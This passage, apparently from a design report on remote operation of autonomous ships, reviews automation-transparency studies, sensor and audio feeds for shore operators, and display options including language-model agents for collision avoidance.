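If people check a system's advice less often, the display may already show what they would have looked up, or they may have stopped looking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants chose unmanned vehicles for missions with the help of an unreliable aid, and could verify its advice with a calculator for a small penalty. When the aid was more transparent, they verified less but their decisions were no more accurate, and they stopped taking extra time over risky decisions. An operator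 who behaved this way would save seconds by not comparing the system's CPA with the radar, but would lose one of the few ways to catch a fault.

In other experiments with unmanned vehicles, transparency helped. Tatasciore et al. (2024) found that greater transparency led people to use advice more accurately and make correct decisions faster. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, the agent was wrong in three of every eight missions. Participants performed better as transparency increased, and they took no longer to respond.

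### Why the findings differ

The findings on speed probably conflict partly because the tasks differed. Participants in the vehicle experiments had to check a proposal against several criteria, and a display of the relevant facts saved them some of that checking. The 34 navigators had to understand what the ship would do, which the planned track already showed, so the reasoning was extra reading. Displaying the CPA for a possible port turn might save time for an operator who would otherwise have to look it up, but it would slow down one who only wants to confirm the planned turn.

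Results also depend on how they are measured. In one reviewed experiment, asking participants questions about the situation showed an improvement in their situation awareness, but asking them to rate their own awareness did not. Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that self-ratings capture confidence more than awareness. "Response time" is also ambiguous because it can mean the time to understand a plan, to accept it or to react to a fault, and a passive operator accepts plans quickly.

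The studies also differ in their participants. Twelve of the 17 reviewed studies used people without professional experience of the task, mostly students and local residents. A navigator who sees a turn to starboard behind a crossing ship can recall the rule, so the label "Rule 15" adds little, but a psychology student may depend on it. The studies had between 10 and 176 participants, and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

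Finally, every reviewed experiment made the system more transparent by adding information, so any improvement in performance could have come from the kind of information or simply from the amount. This gap is the most frustrating one for a designer working with a four-minute window. The research supports showing more than the bare decision, but it does not establish which reason to show when there is room for only one.

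### Showing everything, waiting for a request, or adapting

A designer can always show the reasons, show them when the operator asks, or have the system decide whether to show them based on how complex the traffic is and how much time is left.

Always showing the explanations has the best experimental support. It gave the 34 navigators better awareness without adding to their workload, and it does not depend on the operator noticing that something needs explaining. The layout also stays the same, so operators learn where to look. The drawback is that operators have more to read, even when a single ship is crossing and the track alone would be enough. In a remote operations centre, each additional ship adds more material to the screens.

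Showing reasons on request avoids that drawback, and Jose and colleagues suggested it based on officers' comments in their study. But it only helps if people ask at the right moments. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let participants choose the level of transparency for each unmanned-vehicle mission. Participants chose the higher level on 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when the decision carried greater risk. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed setting.

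This finding is worrying for collision avoidance because a dangerous encounter can look easy. If the system has missed a second ship, the operator sees one target and a routine turn, and has no reason to ask for an explanation. Asking also takes a few seconds, and deciding whether to ask takes effort. Time pressure makes the problem worse. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants detected fewer of a system's errors when they had 12 seconds to judge its advice instead of 25.

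Zhang and colleagues propose a more ambitious framework, which adapts the detail, timing and form of explanations to the risk and the operator's state. It uses data from the ship's system, such as the closest point of approach (CPA), the rule applied and sensor reliability, along with traffic density, visibility, weather and link quality. It also uses the operator's response time, signs of workload, past interventions, and measures of trust and awareness. Software then selects among an overview, the reasons, the uncertainty, other possible actions and an explanation for an emergency takeover.

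In principle, such a system could give an operator with ten minutes a full account and one with two minutes only the essentials. But it could misjudge the operator's state, because the signs are ambiguous. The captains in Konishi and colleagues' simulator responded slowly because they were gathering information, and software that classified their delay as overload might have removed what they were reading. A display that rearranges itself during an encounter also slows the operator, who has to find things again.

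A more serious weakness is that the collision avoidance system would judge how complex an encounter is when it may have misread that encounter. If it has missed a ship, it will classify the traffic as simple and hide the reasons and sensor data that might have revealed the mistake. The proposal comes from a review of other people's studies, so it is best read as a plan for research.

A designer can keep some of the benefit of an adaptive display by adapting it only to things the system can measure reliably, above all the time left. The planned track would stay in the same place throughout. The system would add more detail when that detail could change the decision, and would never remove anything the operator had opened. Operators could learn these few rules in training, which is hardly possible with software that estimates their state of mind.

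Some explanations can be given outside the encounter, when operators have more time. In an earlier experiment with the aid that Pharmer and colleagues used, participants followed its advice 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. They followed 89% of its recommendations to turn right but only 63% of those to turn left, which conflicted with the rule they had learned. As a result, the ships passed closer to each other.

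The researchers then included the collision rules in the aid's calculation and told 72 new participants beforehand which factors it considered. People followed the aid more often and performed better. Because the calculation and the instructions changed together, the improvement may have come as much from advice that fitted the rules as from the explanation. The participants were also psychology students working online, with eight seconds to choose a turn. But explaining the factors beforehand takes little effort, and an operator who learned during training how the planner weighs collision risk against the rules would have less to read when the alert sounds.

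### What to show at ten, five and two minutes

The table is an inference from the evidence above, and nobody has tested these three displays against one another. The time left is the remaining time budget, not TCPA. In the example, the budget is about four minutes when the alert sounds, so the first two rows apply only if the system alerts the operator earlier. The distances to the target assume the delays from the prompt case.

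| Time left to intervene | Distance to target | Show without being asked | Keep available on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6.2 miles | Planned track, its predicted CPA and the deadline; the main reason for the turn and the main argument against it; margin of error; sensor status | Trial manoeuvres, other candidates, full target data |
| 5 minutes | 4.4 miles | Planned track, its predicted CPA and the deadline; one reason; any fault or disagreement that could change the decision | The rest of the analysis and the sensor data |
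| 2 minutes | 3.4 miles | Planned track, its predicted CPA and a countdown; a warning if the target or own ship departs from the plan | Anything the operator has already opened |

With ten minutes available, the operator has time to read all three layers and try out another manoeuvre. The margin of error is worth showing because an error of three degrees in the target's course could put the CPA of the unchanged route anywhere between zero and 0.3 miles. Showing the main argument against the plan also gives the operator something to judge, which may counter the passivity that Madsen and colleagues observed.

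With five minutes left, showing one reason is a compromise. In the example, the display would show "30° to starboard: CPA too small", because an experienced navigator is most likely to question the size of the turn. If own ship were standing on, the display would give the reason for holding course instead. In traffic with several ships, it should also show which ship each turn is for, even if that takes longer to read.

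With two minutes left, the prompt operator needs 115 of the 120 seconds to notice, understand, decide and enter a command, which leaves no time for new reasons. An operator who has followed the encounter since the alert has already seen the reasons and needs to know only whether anything has changed. For an operator who first looks at the screen at this point, even the shortest explanation may come too late. A designer who expects this to happen often should first make the alert earlier and then consider shortening the text.

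## Converting what a crew sees, hears and feels into digital information

Every display in the previous section depends on what the ship's sensors have picked up. An officer on the bridge also notices things without sensors, such as which way another ship is pointing, a whistle ahead or a new vibration in the deck. An operator ashore gets these only if the ship has a sensor for them, and software usually turns them into a symbol, a number or a line of text before they reach the screen.

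### Ship sense and the look-out

Seafarers use the term ship sense for a navigator's feel for the ship and its surroundings, gained from sight, sound, motion and experience. In *Ship sense*, Prison surveyed active mariners, who considered sensing accelerations and balance almost as important as vision. They thought that people acquire ship sense largely through experience and training. In a second study of the same name, Prison, Dahlman and Lundh interviewed eight master mariners, who described shiphandling as a search for harmony between the ship and its environment. The masters drew on spatial awareness, knowledge of the ship's inertia and their navigational instruments. An operator ashore still has the instruments, so remote operation removes only part of ship sense. Both studies recorded mariners' beliefs about their skill and did not measure how much worse they handle a ship when they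 cannot feel it move.

Rule 5 of the COLREGs requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means", so that it can fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision. Radar and AIS cannot replace sight or hearing, because both systems can miss a small boat and neither detects a whistle signal.

The rule does not mention cameras or microphones, so an approving authority has to decide whether they are good enough. *Outlook for Navigation* (Blanke, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) takes the average human look-out as the standard that sensors and software would have to match. This is fair because people have limits too. *Research on Visual Sense of the Officer On Watch* points out that officers cannot judge distance precisely by eye. A fully enclosed bridge also muffles other ships' whistles.

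### Sight: what fits into the pixels

A camera that covers 60° with 1,920 pixels has 32 pixels per degree. At 4.1 nautical miles, the distance of the target in the example, a 200-metre ship seen side-on spans about 48 pixels and a 10-metre boat about 2. A person or a program can recognise a ship from 48 pixels, but 2 pixels could be a boat, a wave crest or a bird.

The target in the example is seen at an angle, with own ship 43° off its port bow. If it is 200 metres long and 30 wide, it appears about 38 pixels across. But if own ship's only camera points forward, an operator watching it would not see the target until own ship turned, because the picture ends 30° either side of the bow and the target bears 047°. Six such cameras would cover the whole horizon.

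Using a zoom lens to narrow the camera's field of view from 60° to 6° enlarges the 10-metre boat to about 24 pixels, but the camera then covers only a sixtieth of the horizon and has to be pointed in the right direction. Radar can provide that direction for a large ship, but for a boat with a weak echo, the camera would have to search, as a look-out does with binoculars.

Published comparisons of cameras with human look-outs favour the cameras but are narrow. ABB's *Electronic lookout for increased ship safety* describes a test in which the company's own camera system could still detect a small pleasure craft at 6.8 kilometres, compared with about 5.8 kilometres expected from the conventional approach. According to Maritime Reporter (2021), the system used a zoom camera with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, mounted ten metres up. The distances for human look-outs were estimates, and ABB ran the test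 with only two boats in clear weather, so the result suggests what a well-aimed camera can do in those conditions.

Distance is harder to estimate from a camera image than direction. *Detecting obstacles from camera image at open sea* (Knébel, 2020) describes a system that estimates both from a single camera. One way to estimate distance is to measure how far a ship's waterline lies below the horizon in the image. For a camera with a 60° field of view mounted 30 metres above the water, that gap is about three pixels when the ship is 4.1 miles away. An error of one pixel would put the ship anywhere between 3.5 and 4.9 miles. From ten metres up, the gap is a fraction of a pixel and the method fails. Radar should therefore supply the distance, and the display should mark any distance that comes from a camera alone.

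A camera is much better at repeating the old compass test. In the example, the target's bearing changes by about 0.4°, or 13 pixels, in the first two minutes. But a one-degree change in own ship's heading moves the whole picture by 32 pixels, so the software has to use the compass heading to correct each image before anyone can judge the target's bearing from it.

At night an officer reads the other ship's lights. The target would show two white masthead lights and, on the side facing own ship, a red sidelight. The COLREGs require a ship of this size to carry masthead lights visible at six miles but sidelights visible at only three, so at 4.1 miles the officer may not yet see the red light. A thermal camera can detect a warm hull in the dark but does not record a lamp's colour. An ordinary camera does, unless the lamp is so bright that it appears white in the image. In dense fog both cameras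 may show nothing, and the system then depends on radar and AIS.

After finding an object, the software has to decide what it is. Newer detectors focus on difficult cases, such as small, low-contrast vessels. *Enhancing Maritime Object Detection in Real-Time with RT-DETR and Data Augmentation* (2025) describes a detector that combines image features at several scales to find these vessels and lets the user trade accuracy for speed. The detector also concentrates on its most reliable candidates, which keeps false targets off the screen but may also leave out a real boat that occupies only two pixels.

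A wrong label can reverse the ships' duties. A power-driven ship normally has to keep clear of a vessel engaged in fishing, even one on its port side. If the software mistook that vessel for an ordinary motor ship, the autonomous ship would hold its course and speed when it should give way. By day, a vessel engaged in fishing shows two black cones, typically about 0.6 metres across. At one mile, each cone takes up less than one pixel in the 60° camera's image, so the software may label a ship "motor vessel" at that distance only because it found no cones.

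For sight, the operator needs to know which directions the cameras cover, whether each picture is usable, and what each label is based on. A label such as "Motor vessel (AIS), type not visible" is more useful than a percentage. The system should also state the distance at which it can detect a small boat in current conditions. If the detector needs ten pixels, the 60° camera will find a 10-metre boat at about one mile. Own ship covers that mile in four minutes, which must include both the operator's delays and the ship's response.

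### Hearing: whistle signals

Ships in sight of one another use the whistle to announce what they are doing. Under Rule 34, one short blast means "I am turning to starboard", two mean "I am turning to port" and three mean "my engines are going astern". Five or more short blasts mean that the crew does not understand the other ship's intentions or doubts that the other ship is doing enough to avoid a collision.

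In restricted visibility, Rule 35 requires a power-driven ship moving through the water to sound one prolonged blast at least every two minutes, and one that has stopped to sound two. Vessels that cannot manoeuvre freely, including those fishing or towing, sound one prolonged blast followed by two short ones. Under Rule 19, a ship that hears a fog signal apparently forward of its beam must slow to the minimum speed at which it can hold its course, unless it has established that there is no risk of collision. If the operator and the software both miss the signal, the ship fails to meet this requirement.

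Ships with enclosed bridges already carry microphones so that the crew can hear sound signals from outside. *Development of Ship Whistle Direction Indicating Systems* (Kwon and Kim, 2015) cites an IMO requirement that this equipment pick up sounds between 70 and 820 hertz from all directions. Kwon and Kim's prototype filters the signals from four microphones and indicates one of eight directions. If the directions are evenly spaced, each covers 45°, which is enough to tell an officer which window to look through. Leidos' patent *Shipboard auditory sensor* proposes classifying the blasts under COLREGs Rules 34 and 35 for autonomous vessels.

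In *Bearing estimation using foghorn sounds*, Gorad, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a more precise method on a cruise vessel in the Gulf of Finland. They filtered the sound and calculated its direction from the phase differences between three microphones. Their best accuracy was 7, presumably in degrees, with the foghorn 3.2 kilometres away. At that distance, 7° corresponds to almost 400 metres to either side. This is accurate enough to show the operator that a ship is somewhere off the starboard bow, but far too coarse for the compass test.

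The software took only 19 milliseconds to process each second of sound. But sound takes more than nine seconds to travel 3.2 kilometres, so the bearing points to where the other ship was when it sounded its horn.

Distance also limits the use of a whistle in the example. The COLREGs give an audible range of about two miles for the whistle of a ship 200 metres long, and the target comes that close only after six minutes. If own ship has still not turned and the target's officer then sounds five short blasts, the last effective moment for the 60° turn has practically passed. The signal is still valuable because it comes from a person who is watching own ship independently of its sensors and thinks something is wrong. An operator on an open bridge would hear it at once, but an operator ashore would learn of it only if the system passed it on. The system should do so even if its own calculations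 indicate no problem.

Miscounting the blasts is a serious error because if a gust of wind hides one of two short blasts, "turning to port" becomes "turning to starboard". The screen should show the number of blasts, the approximate direction and the time, and let the operator replay the recording. "Two short blasts, starboard bow, 14 seconds ago" is better than "target turning to port" because it lets the operator question the interpretation. Rule 34 also requires own ship to signal when it turns, and the microphones can confirm that its whistle worked.

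### Hearing: radio speech turned into text

Crews also talk to other ships and to the shore by very-high-frequency (VHF) radio. A remote operations centre can relay the sound, but an operator with several ships may have several channels open at once. *Automatic Emergency Detection in Naval VHF Transmissions* (Gildevall and Johansson, 2021) reports that one rescue leader at Sweden's rescue centre usually monitors the calls from 56 radio masts, and that simultaneous transmissions can lead to missed emergencies. If the speech is converted to text, the operator can read it when free.

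Researchers measure transcription errors by the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Lall and Liu (2024), in *Contextual Biasing to Improve Domain-specific Custom Vocabulary Audio Transcription without Explicit Fine-Tuning*, tested OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on the speech of officers in simulator exercises in Singapore, then steered it towards a list of standard maritime phrases and place names. Atia, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *SeaAlert*, tested Whisper on artificial distress calls with simulated radio noise. Fraunhofer CML's *marFM®, A Multilingual Automatic Speech Recognizer (ASR) for VHF-Radio Communication* compares other recognisers with the institute's own, marFM, on six hours of real radio traffic in English and German. The institute trained marFM on 56 hours of such recordings.

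| Speech | Recogniser | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator exercises (Lall and Liu) | Whisper | 27.8% |
| | Whisper with maritime word list | 11.1% |
| Artificial distress calls (Atia and colleagues) | Whisper, medium noise | 29.6% |
| | Whisper, high noise | 36.2% |
| Real radio traffic (Fraunhofer CML) | marFM | 31.6% |
| | Three other set-ups | 37.6% to 44.4% |

The rates are not directly comparable because the speech was different each time. The real recordings are the best guide to what an operator would get, and on those even the specialised system made nearly one error for every three words. The 11% from Singapore is encouraging, but it comes from officers who were following the standard phrases in a simulator. According to slides from the Finnish ARPA project (unrelated to the radar function of that name), real seafarers do not follow them.

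An average also doesn't show which words are wrong. In Lall and Liu's examples, plain Whisper turned "Keppel Control", the name of a port control station, into "Capital control", and "crossing ahead of us" into "crossing a herbivast". In an example from Atia and colleagues, the position was transcribed correctly despite the noise, but "MV Ocean Voyager" became "Motive Solution Voyager" and the call sign lost two digits. An operator reading that transcript would know the ship's position but might not be able to identify the ship.

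Training speech recognition on artificial speech full of local names can help it recognise names. *Refining maritime Automatic Speech Recognition by leveraging synthetic speech* (2024) reports that, in tests on radio traffic from the port of Hamburg, this training raised the share of recognised vessel names by about 42 percentage points and cut the word error rate by about 13. Accents and poor sound remain a problem, and the abstract gives only the gains, not the final error rate, which could still be high.

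A ship could also add the names of nearby vessels, which it already receives by AIS, to a word list like Lall and Liu's, but the software might then wrongly transcribe one of those names in a call from somebody else. The ARPA project's plan to convert what seafarers say into standard phrases carries a similar risk. Changing "waiting on VHF channel" to "standing by on VHF channel" is harmless, but a wrong correction would read as smoothly as a right one, so it would be harder to notice than a nonsense word like "herbivast".

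Transcription also takes time. Lall and Liu cut their recordings into ten-second segments. A live system that did the same could add a ten-second delay before the operator saw the first word, while replaying a short message takes only about five seconds.

A transcript is therefore best used to tell the operator that a call has come in and probably concerns own ship. The screen should show the text, mark doubtful names and numbers, and put a replay button beside them. Gildevall and Johansson's model detected most messages that contained a keyword, which is enough for this purpose. An operator should not agree a manoeuvre with another ship from the text alone, since one transcription error can turn "port" into "starboard". Fraunhofer CML's *marFM® and marFM® mobile* likewise describes marFM as a supplement to the radio.

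### Touch and motion

A navigator on board feels the engine through the deck, the heel in a turn and the push when the ship speeds up or slows down. Motion sensors measure most of this well. Accelerometers record vibration and changes in speed, gyroscopes record how fast the ship is turning and rolling, and other sensors show whether the rudder and engine have followed an order.

Sensors can detect some motions better than the body can. When own ship in the example turns at 20° per minute at 15 knots, the sideways acceleration is about half a percent of gravity. An officer would hardly feel it and would notice the turn by watching the bow swing, but a gyroscope easily measures the rate of turn. If own ship turned at only half the planned rate, its heading after 15 seconds would be 2.5° behind the plan, which is easy to overlook. The gyroscope would already show the shortfall. Showing the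 expected and measured rates side by side is a simple way to restore some of the feel for how the ship responds to the helm.

Vibration is hard to send ashore. A five-bladed propeller turning 100 times a minute shakes the hull about eight times a second, and a sensor has to take more than 16 readings a second to capture that. The software on board would normally analyse the readings and send a summary, such as "propeller vibration three times normal". An officer who knows the ship might be able to tell from the feel of the vibration that there is a rope around the propeller or shallow water under the keel. The summary leaves out the cause unless somebody has trained the software to recognise it.

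Byeon, Grundmann and Burmeister's *Remote-Controlled Tug Operation via VR/AR* describes an attempt to make up for the senses a remote operator loses, as part of a German project on uncrewed harbour tugs. The operator wore virtual-reality goggles that showed a bridge and its instruments. In the simulator, the test person first steered with hand-held game controllers and found the manoeuvres difficult. Real tug control levers worked best with the goggles, because the test person could feel the position of each lever. When the researchers moved to a scale model on the water, they added a 360° camera, and the operator felt less cut off than in the simulator.

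The levers restored the feel of giving an order, but not the feel of the tug's response. A lever pushed fully forward feels the same whether or not the propeller is turning, so the operator still had to check the response on a display. The researchers recorded both ordered and actual values once a second, and an operator needs to compare the two. The operator noticed no significant delay, but the model was close by, and the researchers want a trial on a real tug before drawing a final conclusion.

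Reproducing the ship's motion ashore could do harm if the link is slow. With the 30-second delay in Kato's experiment, an operator in a chair that tilted with the ship would feel the previous turn while ordering the next one.

Some operators doubt that any equipment is enough. For *Autonomous and remotely operated service operation vessels in wind farms*, Degrell (2023) interviewed people who hold service vessels in position beside wind turbines. Degrell concludes that high-risk tasks, in which lives are at stake, time is short and the outcome is uncertain, need a competent person on board who can take control. A close encounter between ships fits that description. But the evidence comes from interviews and observation, and work within metres of a turbine depends more on touch than an avoiding turn begun at four miles. In open water the operator mostly has to choose a manoeuvre and check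 that the ship carries it out, and a measured rate of turn is an adequate substitute for touch in that work.

### When sensors disagree or their data are old

The operator ashore sees the output of many processing steps, and an error in any of them can look like a real condition at sea. The main defence is to compare readings from different sensors after the software has aligned them in time. The table gives typical ages of the data before transmission to shore adds further delay.

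| Information | Typical age or delay on board |
|---|---|
| Camera image | Less than a second |
| AIS position of a ship steering a steady course at 15 knots | Up to 6 seconds |
| Whistle from two miles away | 11 seconds |
| Radio transcript, in ten-second segments | Up to 10 seconds, plus processing |
| ARPA course after the target turns | Up to 3 minutes to settle |

The last row matters most in a close encounter. ARPA needs several radar sweeps to work out a new course, so its symbol shows the old course for a while after the target turns. The camera shows the change sooner. If the target in the example turned 30° to starboard, its width in the picture would grow from 38 to 48 pixels at the same distance, while a 30° turn to port would shrink it to 18. A disagreement between the camera and ARPA may therefore be the first sign of a turn, and software that averaged the two courses would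 hide it.

In other cases, one sensor cannot detect the object at all. A wooden boat may appear on camera but not on radar, and a ship in fog may appear on radar but not on camera. Averaging makes no sense here either, because the system has to decide whether an object is there. It can reasonably follow Rule 7, under which a ship in doubt must assume that a risk exists. The system should keep the wooden boat on the screen, mark it as "camera only", and plan for it until better evidence rules it out. This approach produces more false targets, and wave crests in rough weather could add a great many.

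### Raw feeds and processed symbols

A symbol on a chart needs very little data, is quick to read, and shows distance, course and CPA, which an operator cannot judge well from a picture. A camera picture or a sound recording takes longer to interpret, but it may contain something that the software missed. The insurer Skuld warns in *The role of the lookout* that officers can come to rely on electronic aids and stop looking out of the window. An operator ashore who has only symbols cannot look outside to check them.

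Operators also lose raw feeds first when the link is poor. In the tug project, the researchers switched off the 360° video whenever the connection ran by satellite, because bandwidth was limited and the delay was longer. Far from land, where satellite may be the only link, an operator would then have only symbols to rely on. The virtual bridge showed the quality of each connection on a scale from 1 to 5. That helps to explain a broken picture, but an operator could act more easily on the age of the picture in seconds.

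A compromise is to send small still images of targets instead of full video. Six compressed video streams might need 24 million bits per second. An image 200 pixels square, cropped around the target, might need 80,000 bits, which even a link of one million bits per second can carry in a tenth of a second. With the image displayed beside the target's symbol, the operator could see at a glance whether a ship is there and roughly which way it is pointing.

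With a cut-out, the operator can only confirm what the software has already found. To catch a missed ship, the operator needs the wider view, with a box around every detected object. The system has missed any ship without a box, and an empty box may mean a false target or a wrong position. This check is fast because the operator compares shapes instead of reading.

However, the boxes will only be in the right place if the software combines each image with a compass heading from the same moment. While own ship turns at 20° per minute, the 60° camera's picture shifts sideways by almost 11 pixels per second. If the heading is five seconds older than the image, each box will be more than 50 pixels off, which is more than the width of the target. The operator would then see an unboxed ship and an empty box in the middle of the manoeuvre, and might stop a correct turn. The ship should therefore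 match the readings by time and draw the boxes on board, before the link can delay the image and heading by different amounts.

An operator supervising several ships cannot watch every camera, so the normal view has to use symbols. When an alert sounds, a cropped camera image of the target should appear automatically, with the wide view, the whistle recording and the last radio call one click away. Each item should show how old it is. If the picture freezes, the system should grey it out at once, because an old picture of a target on a steady course looks just like a new one.

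## Choosing between screen, speech and touch

An operator looking at another ship's display when an alert comes up will not see the planned track or the camera image. A spoken alert or a vibrating wristband would reach the operator at once, but neither can show where own ship is going. The designer has to choose a channel for each piece of information, allowing for what the operator's eyes, ears and hands are already doing.

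### Tracks on a chart

A planned manoeuvre is a series of positions over time, and a chart shows those positions directly. An operator who reads "turn to 060° in 2 min 30 s" has to imagine where own ship will start to turn, how far it will travel while turning and where the target will be by then. On a chart, the operator can see own ship pass well behind the target.

A chart can also show a danger that a correct sentence leaves out. Suppose the radar shows the second ship from the time budget section, one mile east of own ship and slightly behind it, but the planner has not accounted for it. The sentence "turn to 060°, CPA 1.17 miles" would still be true of the first target. On the chart, the operator could see that the turn heads towards the second ship, which own ship would pass at less than 0.1 miles.

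A plain line can also mislead, because it shows where a ship will go but not when. If own ship turns back to north after ten minutes, its track crosses the target's. The target passes the crossing point about nine minutes before own ship, but the lines alone suggest a collision. Jose and colleagues drew their tracks as dots, spaced further apart at higher speeds, and also used dots for the other ships' predicted positions. Labelling the dots every three minutes would let an operator match the two ships' positions without counting dots.

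A predicted track drawn as a line also looks more certain than it is. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain* (Saghafian, Park and colleagues, 2025) summarises a survey of 69 Swedish pilots about a portable device that predicts the ship's course. The pilots used it often and valued it, but many had taught themselves to use it, and they struggled to detect sensor errors. A track based on a faulty heading looks as precise as a correct one. Drawing the track as a band would show the normal margin of error, but a sensor failure would still require a separate message.

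### Symbols, tables and short text

Symbols are the quickest format for information that falls into a few fixed categories, such as "dangerous target" or "give way". They fail when the operator has forgotten what one means, since nobody has time to look it up. Colours need particular care because red and green already mean port and starboard at sea.

Tables suit exact figures and comparisons between manoeuvres, but they take longer to read, and an operator reading one is not watching the chart. Jose and colleagues reduced the need to search by placing each explanation in a tinted box directly under its manoeuvre.

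Text is necessary for information that cannot be drawn. A chart can show a rejected turn to port, but not that Rule 15 was the reason for rejecting it. It also cannot show a condition, such as "will turn if the other ship has not acted in four minutes". When own ship stands on, the operator can see from the words "standing on" beside its straight track that it is holding its course deliberately.

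Text explanations can easily become too long. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tested a system for a small vessel in a harbour. When something unusual appears, such as a flag that means divers are in the water, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images) picks one of several short paths drawn on the camera picture and gives a reason. One explanation was about 50 words long and gave the same advice, to go slowly, three times. The operators who supervised five runs from shore preferred short phrases. The researchers therefore recommend brief text that the operator can expand. This seems right for a close encounter as well, although five runs of a single scenario are weak evidence.

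### Augmented reality

Augmented reality adds graphics to the operator's view of the real scene. An operator ashore would see them on the camera picture, and an officer on the bridge could see them through a head-mounted display. *Toward Functional Augmented Reality in Marine Navigation* (Procee, Borst and colleagues, 2017) proposes a red box on a dangerous target, a red fence around the area to avoid, and a route marked with green lights like those on a runway. This was a design concept, and simulator tests were still planned.

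Adding information to the camera view means operators can look in one place. In Christensen and colleagues' trials, operators had to divide their attention between a map and a camera view. They asked for the camera view to show the hazard's distance and bearing, their own ship's path and a recommended corridor. The researchers would still keep the map for an overview.

It makes sense to keep both the camera overlay and the chart, because the overlay is good for showing which ship the alert concerns and roughly where it is, while the chart is better for distances. With the 60° camera from the previous section, mounted 30 metres above the water, all the sea more than two miles away fits into about ten rows of pixels. An operator could not tell from a path drawn on that strip whether own ship would pass the target at 0.6 miles or at 1.2.

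A forward camera would show neither the target in the example nor own ship's new course of 060°, so the system would have to switch cameras or put an arrow at the edge of the image. An overlay such as a solid fence could also hide a small boat that occupies only two pixels, so the graphics should be thin outlines that the operator can switch off. For a head-worn display on the bridge, the software must also correct the graphics for the ship's motion and the wearer's position and direction of view, or the box may mark the wrong ship.

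### Spoken alerts

A short spoken alert can direct an operator to the right ship while the operator is looking elsewhere. But the listener cannot skim speech or glance back at a figure, and a spoken countdown is out of date by the end of the sentence. Spoken alerts also compete with other speech, such as a radio call or a conversation with a colleague. If two ships raise alerts at the same time, one alert has to wait.

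Marine radio gives some idea of how speech fails. Porathe, Eklund and Goransson note in *Voice and Text Messaging in Ship Communication* that misunderstandings over voice radio have contributed to accidents. Crews of different nationalities have trouble pronouncing English and understanding each other, and many do not use the standard phrases. The researchers suggest text messages when communication is not time-critical.

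A synthetic voice can keep to standard phrases and pronounce them the same way every time. The listener may still mishear a number, so any important course or distance should also be on the screen. Skraaning and Jamieson found some evidence in favour of speech in a nuclear control room, where situation awareness improved in the experiment that added spoken feedback. They also changed the visual displays, so the improvement may not have come from the voice.

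### Conversations between ships

Unlike an alert, a dialogue lets the other person ask questions. Hodne, Skåden and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships*, studied dialogue between an autonomous ship and people outside it. They want officers on other ships and staff at shore stations to be able to ask the ship about its status, decisions and intentions in ordinary language. The ship would answer by itself, so its operator would have fewer radio calls to handle.

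Two of the researchers, Hodne and Skåden (2022), had built an earlier prototype for a master's thesis, *Automation Transparency For Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Through Conversational User Interfaces*. They gave the language model GPT-3 written descriptions of the ship's surroundings. Nine ship officers and vessel traffic operators tried the prototype in scenarios based on real accidents, including the collision between the *Scot Carrier* and the *Karin Høj*. The participants felt that the conversation gave them situation awareness, though a fluent wrong answer could have given them the same feeling.

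The 2024 study used a working prototype in a ship simulator. Boerger (2025) reports in *AI in marine radio* that the prototype combined several AI models to understand a question and speak a reply, and that the researchers compared it with a human officer in the same scenario. Its answers were coherent, but participants trusted it less than the officer. Hodne and colleagues give three main reasons: the prototype was not connected to an autonomy system, so some of its answers were wrong; its speech lacked human intonation; and participants felt that it could not collaborate.

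Their distrust was sensible because the answers were wrong. If the researchers had improved the voice without making that connection, people might have trusted the same wrong answers more.

Collaboration with other ships is harder to add than a better voice. Three of the four officers in Jose and colleagues' study wanted to call the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre. If the target's officer in the example asked own ship to pass ahead and the language model agreed, the planner might still turn to starboard half a minute later. A cautious designer would let the model report only the planned manoeuvre, for instance "I am turning to starboard and will pass behind you", and refer any request to the operator. The operator would also need a record of what the model had told other ships.

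Developers also plan to test such systems outside the simulator. In 2025, a British programme began developing a language model that talks to other vessels on behalf of uncrewed ones, and sea trials are planned in the Plymouth and Portsmouth trial areas (SWZ|Maritime, *UK trials voice for uncrewed vessels*, 2025).

### Language models that answer the operator

The operator could also question the system directly. Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018), in *Keep Me in the Loop*, combined a conversational agent with a graphical display and found that this could help operators of autonomous systems stay aware of the situation. *Exploring interaction with remote autonomous systems using conversational agents*, in which 12 marine scientists and engineers used a prototype, presents such agents as a hands-free way to give key information briefly. But those operators were following missions, not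 deciding within minutes whether to stop a turn.

Delay is the most obvious obstacle. Christensen and colleagues compared models on 40 harbour scenes and scored how well each model's text identified the hazard, its implications and a safe response. GPT-4.1 took 5.7 seconds on average and scored 0.83 out of 1. The slowest of the leading set-ups, a version of GPT-5, took 59 seconds and scored 0.87. The system took about 30 seconds in the runs on the water.

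In the example, an operator who responds promptly has 25 seconds to spare before the turn begins. If the operator takes 3 seconds to ask a question aloud, the model takes 6 to generate a reply and the reply takes 12 to read aloud, the exchange would use 21 seconds. If the model needed 30 seconds to generate the reply, the turn would begin before the operator heard it. The generation times are from 2025 models, and newer ones may well be quicker.

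The errors are more troubling because they can be hard to spot. Some models missed small hazards such as the diving flag but still advised slowing down or keeping clear, so their text looked reasonable. A good description also did not guarantee a good manoeuvre. The best model chose a path that most human raters accepted in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for holding position. The study covered hazards seen by a camera, not encounters under the COLREGs, so these error rates may not apply to collision avoidance.

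How faithfully a language model's text explains a ship's decision depends on what the model is connected to. In Ma, Wang and colleagues' *Navigation-GPT* (2025), ordinary software calculates the CPA and TCPA, but language models determine the type of encounter and recommend the manoeuvre. The system's text therefore does not report a separate planner's reasoning. If a cost-based planner were steering the ship, Navigation-GPT might recommend the same turn for a different reason, and the operator would learn nothing about the planner's priorities.

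The faulty planner from the section on extracting reasons chose to turn to port because its penalty for crossing ahead was 4 points instead of 40. A language model trained on the COLREGs but given only the chosen turn could generate a plausible, false reason for it, such as avoiding shallow water to starboard, which would hide the fault.

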